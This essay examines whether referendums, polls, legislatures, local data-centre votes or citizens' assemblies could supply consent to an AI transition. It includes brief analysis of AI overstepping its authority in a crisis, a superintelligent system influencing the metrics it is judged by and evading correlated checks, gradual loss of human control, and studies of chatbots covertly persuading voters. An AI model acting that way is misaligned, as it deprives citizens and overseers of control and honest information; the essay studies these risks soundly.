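Several companies are trying to build AI systems that could bring about an AI transition, in which AI would do most of a society's economically and politically important work and make many of its decisions. No country has held a national vote on whether to build advanced AI. So far the public has mostly had a say through petitions, polls, local votes on data centres and ordinary elections.

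### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

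More than 50,000 people soon signed the petition, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety. The total had passed 100,000 by the end of 2025. But a petition doesn't count the people who disagree, so it can't show what most people want.

The statement doesn't define strong public buy-in. It could mean 60% support in a poll, a referendum in one country or agreement across the world. Whoever decides that the condition has been met will have much of the power, as with the "higher" consensus that Taiwan's premier wanted on nuclear energy.

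When the Future of Life Institute launched the statement, it complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent", and it was right that nobody had asked the public.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans oppose building superintelligence when pollsters ask about it on its own. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

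Fewer people want to stop AI development when they can choose to slow it instead. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same preference for slowing over stopping. In another poll, in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

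Pollsters can also create a majority by adding answers together. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% wanted either no superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or no superhuman AI at all. That figure combines people who would eventually accept superhuman AI with people who never would. Swedish politicians could similarly combine the three options in the 1980 nuclear power referendum.

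The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents had to choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or the temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
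| No local data centres, or local data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or no local data centres | 47% | 38% |

The temporary ban would have applied to any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters want it, and an AI company that only 21% do.

The answers are still consistent. Mandatory standards beat both alternatives head-to-head, so these voters had a clear favourite. The Brexit ballot could not have revealed one. But people may disagree about what the standards should require. The option mentioned guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. It did not specify what should happen if no company could build working guardrails.

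In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This condition closely resembles the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of voters agreed with the condition and chose standards over the ban. They may have thought that good standards would include the condition, or that AI could become more powerful than today's without becoming smarter than humans. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially ones that mention no drawback.

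People respond more mildly to questions about AI in general. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter how great its benefits.

Concern about AI also varies widely by age. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. As with Brexit, the youngest voters will live longest with the result and are the least likely to share the oldest voters' view.

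These polls are good evidence that Americans want more control over AI development. But they cover only one country, and most people an AI transition would affect live elsewhere. They also can't authorize anything, because respondents act only for themselves. Opinions may change during a real campaign or once there is a detailed proposal, as they did over Chile's new constitution.

### Data centres on the ballot

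Americans have used local votes to limit the data centres that house AI. On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

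Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding and only showed public opinion. Most of the others have legal force. A town that bans data centres has authorized its officials to refuse them on behalf of all residents, including those who wanted the jobs or tax revenue.

Two towns gave voters a continuing say over large developments. In Grove City, Ohio, any development now requires voter approval if it covers more than 50 acres, or if it needs more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a planned data centre requires voter approval if it costs more than $450 million.

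*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters in ten states who worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. The ballot results should therefore not be read as votes against superintelligence. A voter may use a chatbot every day but oppose a data centre next door, or fear superintelligence but accept a data centre that only stores photographs.

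The places that voted were probably not typical either. As with fluoridation, a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where many people already object. A company that loses in one town can build in another, much as Oxitec released its mosquitoes on other islands in the Florida Keys. No town can decide whether AI development continues, though enough refusals could slow it.

### What legislators were elected to do

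Elected politicians could make that decision for a whole country, but so far they have mostly regulated AI instead. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46. Part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

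Europeans had elected that parliament in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so they could hardly have given it a mandate on chatbots. Its members had to use their own judgment, as Burke recommended.

Some parties did make promises about AI. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority in Parliament with about 34% of the vote, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to do this. In the United States, the Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

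Trump therefore did what his party had said it would do. Dahl's objection still applies, because few people can have voted for Trump mainly to get rid of that order. Even a voter who did would have supported one change in the rules for AI companies, which is much less than choosing an AI transition.

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress adopts safeguards. But Mousicos reported at the end of October 2026 that Congress had still passed no law to regulate AI.

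Campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence outright, a position Miotti (2026) defends in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, debated superintelligence in 2026. The debate may persuade ministers to act, but to change the law they would still need the elected House of Commons to pass a bill.

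Legislators who regulate AI without banning it have permitted companies to build it, since a company may normally develop any product the law does not forbid. But permission to sell a product is weaker than authorization to act on everyone's behalf. A state that licenses casinos, for example, has not decided that its citizens should gamble. If AI transforms society, a law about safety plans will not be evidence that legislators chose that transformation.

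### Consultations without power

AI companies have asked members of the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. That year, Meta and Stanford University also brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave.

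In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that companies decide whether and how to use this advice, and he compares such exercises to market research. He adds that participants are asked how they would change the technology but never whether it should exist. Both points seem right. The participants may have improved the chatbots, but they couldn't stop the company from doing anything.

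Government-run consultations can also have little power. Belgium chose 60 citizens by lot to discuss AI over three weekends in early 2024. They presented their recommendations in April, a month after the European Parliament passed the AI Act. None of these consultations on AI led to a vote, whereas a referendum followed Ireland's assembly on abortion, which was also advisory.

### "Who elected you and Sam Altman?"

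In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI.

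A year later Axios, a news site, reported that some people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should eventually take over some of the decisions humans now make. Castro reports that Amodei said this was not his view and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the idea to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Earlier that month, Altman had called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

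In a September 2026 television interview quoted by Lovely, Amodei was asked whether he would give AI technology to the government. He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could, and preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. He has also written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If he is right about both, companies could build the technology before governments have arranged to govern it jointly.

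Lovely thinks a legitimate process would have started by asking whether to build such AI at all. He writes that no one voted for it, "nor would they if given the chance". He is right that no one voted for it, but polls only partly support his forecast of how people would vote, since most voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban. Nobody has asked voters to choose between finished proposals, one of which would lead to superintelligence.

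Amodei and Altman answer to their boards and to the law, which give them the right to run a company but not to make a transformative choice for everyone else. They also could not claim that the public has informally entrusted them with that choice, because Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

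## Could a vote supply consent to an AI transition?

Early in 2026 the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley called for a referendum on AI, but admitted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* that he had "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Suppose the US Congress wrote a ballot anyway, since most of the leading AI companies are American, and asked voters this question:

"May companies build superintelligence once a federal regulator has certified that people can control it?"

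The American constitution does not provide for national referendums, so the vote would be advisory, as the Brexit vote was.

### What a yes would mean

A yes vote could lead to very different societies. Companies might sell superintelligent systems much as they now sell software, with most of the income going to their owners. Or the government might tax those companies heavily and pay everyone a share. Some yes voters would be happy for AI to run courts and ministries, while others would want it only to look for new medicines. People who voted no would also disagree among themselves. Some would want a permanent ban, some would accept superintelligence in twenty years, and some would distrust the regulator.

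Congress could reduce this problem by publishing the law it meant to pass, as Ireland's government did before the abortion referendum. The law would have to specify how much risk is acceptable. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A voter who would accept that risk wants a different law from one who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance, even if both vote yes. Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that top AI executives privately put the chance of everyone dying at 20% and would accept that risk. Harris names nobody, so this is hearsay, but voters would need to know how much risk the regulator would allow.

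### Who would vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and superintelligence built in California would affect the other 96% too. An essay in Tech Policy Press warns that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would leave everyone else "managing the consequences".

A yes vote would also have wider effects than a no vote. If Americans voted yes, everyone might have to live with superintelligence, whereas a no vote wouldn't stop companies elsewhere from building it. Suppose five countries could build it and each holds an independent vote with a 20% chance of a yes. Each country would probably refuse, but the chance that at least one votes yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

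A world referendum would fit the decision better, but nobody has the authority to hold one, and many governments don't allow free votes. Facebook came closest when it let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*). For a vote in December 2012, the company promised to follow the result if 30% of its roughly one billion users took part. About 670,000 did, fewer than one in a thousand, and 88% of them opposed the proposed changes. Facebook made the changes anyway and stopped holding votes.

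### Consenting to something nobody can predict

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. This leaves open the possibility that humanity could consent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it could not. He has said in interviews that building superintelligence is an unethical experiment on human subjects, because people cannot consent to something that nobody can explain or predict.

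Roman Yampolskiy's argument goes back to papers from around 2020, which he drew together in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). In one of them he argued that people cannot consistently predict which actions a more intelligent system will take, even if they know its goals. Medical researchers must tell volunteers about the risks before an experiment. If nobody can describe the risks, nobody can give informed consent, and the researchers may not go ahead no matter how many people have volunteered.

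Being unable to predict a system's actions does not by itself make consent impossible, though. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing each movement the surgeon will make, because she knows what the surgeon is trying to achieve and how often it works. People might likewise consent to superintelligence if they had good evidence about what it would try to do. They don't have that evidence now, because methods for checking an AI system's goals are still unreliable. So Yampolskiy is probably right that today's voters cannot consent, but his argument does not show that consent will always be impossible.

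Even with better evidence, though, the people who voted no would not have consented.

### Outvoted with nowhere to go

Anyone who thinks a vote could settle the matter therefore has to argue that it gives authority without individual consent. Their best argument is that any outcome will be forced on someone. A woman who fears superintelligence cannot avoid it once it is built, and a man with a fatal disease who hopes AI will find a cure cannot escape a worldwide ban. If both had to consent, neither building it nor banning it would be permissible. On Waldron's and Christiano's view, giving each of them one vote at least treats them as equals, unlike letting a few executives decide.

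Yampolskiy could reply that a company that builds superintelligence exposes the woman to a danger, whereas a ban leaves the man with a disease he already had. We usually let people take a risky drug themselves but don't let them give it to their neighbours. This seems a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. But a ban still needs justification, because a government that stops willing companies from making a medicine is also using force.

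The majority would owe the losing side more than an equal vote. If the yes side won, the government could guarantee everyone an income from the gains and let people insist on a human doctor or judge, which would matter to people who disliked the change. But nobody can opt out of a risk that everyone will die, and no payment would compensate them if it happened. A majority that wanted to go ahead would therefore have to make that risk very small before the vote.

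### Whether later voters could take it back

An AI transition would also give AI systems many of a society's decisions. Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies how people could govern advanced AI, examines a cautious version in which a superintelligent system gets authority over one defined area, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must renew its authority regularly. Rost also assumes that the system genuinely tries to do its job.

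Rost argues that even under these conditions, the usual accounts of legitimate government fail because they assume that rulers and citizens think in roughly the same way. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if reasonable citizens could accept the reasons for it, which they cannot do if they cannot follow those reasons. Rost distinguishes two causes of this failure to understand. If people merely lack the tools to read the system's reasoning, engineers may eventually supply them. But if the reasoning is beyond human minds, people could see all of it and still not understand it, whereas a patient reader can follow even a 200-page judicial opinion.

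However, people often obey experts they don't understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this account, citizens need to know only how well the authority has performed. Most people could not follow a central bank's models, but they can see whether prices are stable. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority but thinks it weakens as the system becomes more capable. A superintelligent system could influence the figures by which people judge it, and perhaps only that system could determine whether those figures still measure what people care about.

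Legislators can question a central bank's governor, read its published minutes and refuse to reappoint its leaders. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing a serious abuse. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If they all depend on whether the legislators understand what the institution is doing, they may fail together, and the chance that all three miss it is closer to one in ten. Rost thinks checks on a superintelligent system would fail together in this way, and that a legal power to switch it off would not help people who could not tell when to use it.

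Rost's conclusion is less secure if several independent systems check one another, a case the paper leaves for later work. People could also, as Rost recommends, give AI authority only where they can easily judge the results. But the argument implies that after any vote that hands over decisions, later voters must be able to tell whether the arrangement is working, as well as have the legal right to end it. If they can't tell, the vote comes close to Mill's contract of slavery, whatever the constitution says about renewal.

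### An assembly for the whole world

Some people want a body drawn from all of humanity to give the consent that a national referendum can't. Landemore, who defended the intelligence of large groups in *Democratic Reason*, made an early case with two colleagues for letting randomly chosen citizens govern AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, should set the pace of AI development.

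In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang compare the races between AI companies and between the United States and China to Rousseau's parable of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Each would rather share the stag, so he will stay if he trusts the others to stay.

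Suppose two countries each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should slow down if p is above two thirds. Landemore and Tang think an assembly could make each country more confident that the other will slow down, because every side could believe the assembly, while rivals will not believe inspectors hired by the companies.

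This is an attractive feature of the plan, since a witness needs credibility but not the right to command anyone. But the plan works only if leaders would rather slow down together than win. If racing ahead of a rival that slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, a country should race whatever it expects the other to do. President Trump seems to see it that way. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). An assembly might persuade citizens to press their leaders to prefer slowing down together, which would be easier in the United States than in China.

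Landemore had set out a fuller plan a month earlier in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then debate the draft online. If there was time, countries would hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible, before a global assembly approved or changed the text. She accepts that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", because the people consulted might not be representative. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them, but that answer depends on there being time to correct the mistake.

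The final text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. The text might influence governments, but it would not amount to anyone's consent to an AI transition, and a few hundred people chosen by lot cannot consent for everyone else. Her questions also include whether people want anything from AI at all, which companies did not ask in their earlier consultations.

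### Nobody voted on electricity

Electricity, cars and the internet all spread without a referendum. People bought what they found useful, and governments dealt with the dangers as they learned about them. Sidley rejects the view that AI can spread the same way, but there is a good case for it. Buying lets people choose for themselves, which a referendum can't do for the losing side. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, and nobody forced them to use it. No legislature in 1990 could have written a sensible ballot question about the internet, and a vote might have fixed a bad answer in law.

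Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI and for people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Nobody elected Henry Ford either, but there are better reasons to doubt that AI is like the car. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed to very little, and her neighbour who loses his job to AI has agreed to nothing. Governments also learned about cars from accidents, and a country can learn this way only from disasters it survives. The United States required carmakers to fit seat belts only in 1968, after more than a million Americans had died on the roads.

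Legislators could act earlier, and a law they passed would have the ordinary authority of representative government. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists several obstacles to this, including the speed of change, competition between countries, and companies' ability to choose places with weaker rules. These are reasons to doubt that legislators will act in time, but a referendum would be even slower.

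Frazier proposes something between a market and a vote. Mining companies often seek a "social licence", the acceptance of the people affected, in addition to a legal permit, and Frazier thinks AI companies need one too. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months, then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to sell it to the federal government.

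The plan is practical because it uses the government's power as a customer and needs no agreement with China. But the council could decide only how AI behaves, not whether companies build superintelligence, and companies willing to give up federal contracts could ignore it. It is also hard to tell when a company has gained or lost a social licence, because no formal vote decides it.

### Voters who ask the chatbot

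AI systems could influence a referendum on AI, because they can discuss the ballot question with millions of people at once, each in a separate conversation. Earlier referendums, such as Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, did not have this problem.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate the chatbot promoted by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

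The same team tested a real ballot question, a Massachusetts measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, on about 500 people, according to Scientific American. The chatbot argued for or against the measure, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points on average. Support rose by nearly 15 points among people who had been sceptical, according to PsyPost, which suggests that chatbots may have more influence where party loyalties matter less. These are points on the opinion scale, not shares of the vote, so someone who moves from 20 to 34 still opposes the measure. About 57% of voters rejected the measure in November 2024.

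A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared 19 AI models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive set-up could move opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and 26 points among people who had disagreed, but that it also made more false claims.

All these people talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three states, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject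 could come up naturally. Others used an unaltered version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The difference seems to be mainly because the subject rarely came up during the eight weeks. By the end, 40% of the people with the altered chatbot had never seen it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it.

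Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That is reassuring about everyday use, but less so about a referendum campaign, when many voters would themselves ask a chatbot how to vote. Suppose a fifth of voters did so, every chatbot argued for the same side, and a third of the 21-point effect lasted until polling day. The result would move by 0.2 × 21 ÷ 3, or 1.4 points. This rough guess combines figures from different studies. For comparison, a shift of about 1.9 points would have reversed the Brexit result.

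Chatbots could sway voters even without a conspiracy. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. AI companies would have an obvious interest in the result of a referendum on superintelligence, as California's insurers did in the ballot fight of 1988. Unlike the insurers, they would also own the chatbots that voters consulted at home.

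Telling voters about that interest may help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Congress could also ban chatbots from recommending how to vote, though banning them from discussing the ballot question would take away a useful source of information. Most of the claims that Lin's team checked were accurate, and a voter who changes her mind because she has learned something true is better informed. But she cannot easily tell a true claim from a false one, especially about a technology that the chatbot may understand better than she does.

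### A vote to pause

Congress could instead ask voters whether to ban superintelligence until a later vote lifts the ban. A majority for the ban would be easier to interpret than a majority for building superintelligence, because voters would be choosing to keep technology much like what they already have rather than permitting something nobody has seen. Later voters could also lift a ban in a day, but they might be unable to get rid of superintelligence once it existed.

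But some harms of a pause are permanent. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. That is 0.075% of eight billion, so a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300, to prevent as many deaths as it allowed. This calculation leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing, and counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9.

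On these figures, someone who thinks a year of safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point should vote for the pause. Someone who thinks the research would achieve nothing, or that the risk is already tiny, should vote against it. People who disagree about a pause may therefore share the same values but have different estimates of what researchers would learn.

A pause might also be harder to reverse than it looks. If only the United States paused, its companies might never catch up with Chinese ones. If every country paused but chips kept improving, companies might make several years' progress within months of the ban ending, which would leave little time to notice a problem. Lifting a ban with no end date also takes a majority, as does withdrawing permission. Congress could set an expiry date for either, as Jefferson wanted for all laws.

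The earlier argument for a higher threshold would at first support requiring more than a simple majority to go ahead, but it would weaken with every year in which researchers learned little and people died of diseases that AI might have cured. A ballot with only these two options would also leave out mandatory safety standards, which most Americans prefer to a temporary ban.

### If nobody decides

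There may never be a ballot of either kind. A hospital might let AI decide which patients to see first because it makes fewer mistakes than tired nurses. A court might use it for small claims, and a ministry might let it draft the budget. Each of these choices would be sensible, and officials would have the authority to make it. Suppose a country hands 10% of its remaining human decisions to AI every year. No single year would look like an AI transition, but after seven years people would make only about 48% of the decisions they make now, and after 22 years fewer than 10%.

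Rost describes how this could happen even to a legislature that had given AI authority over only one area. The system does well there, so the legislature gives it another area. Rost writes that "each individual delegation is democratically authorized", but together the delegations take away most of the legislature's power. A crisis can speed this up. If a system stops an epidemic by going beyond its authority, legislators will be tempted to retroactively approve its actions.

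Authorizing each step is different from authorizing the result. Someone who lends a friend $20 every week for ten years has agreed to each loan, but never decided to give away more than $10,000. Gradual change does let people see how each step works and stop after a bad one. Few people now want to undo the Industrial Revolution, which nobody voted for, but it took generations, and most of the workers who went through it had no vote. People can stop a gradual AI transition only while they still know how to do the work themselves, and while a hospital or company that refuses to use AI can keep up with those that use it.

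A country could decide in advance which steps need a vote, as Grove City has done for large developments and Britain did in 2011 for many transfers of power to the EU. A similar law could require a referendum before any AI system gets the final say in criminal trials, military command or the writing of laws. This would give opponents a clear occasion to object and let voters judge something more definite than superintelligence. The law would not cover companies, which could replace most of their workers and managers without any government's permission. Officials could also evade it by keeping a human in charge who signs whatever the system recommends.
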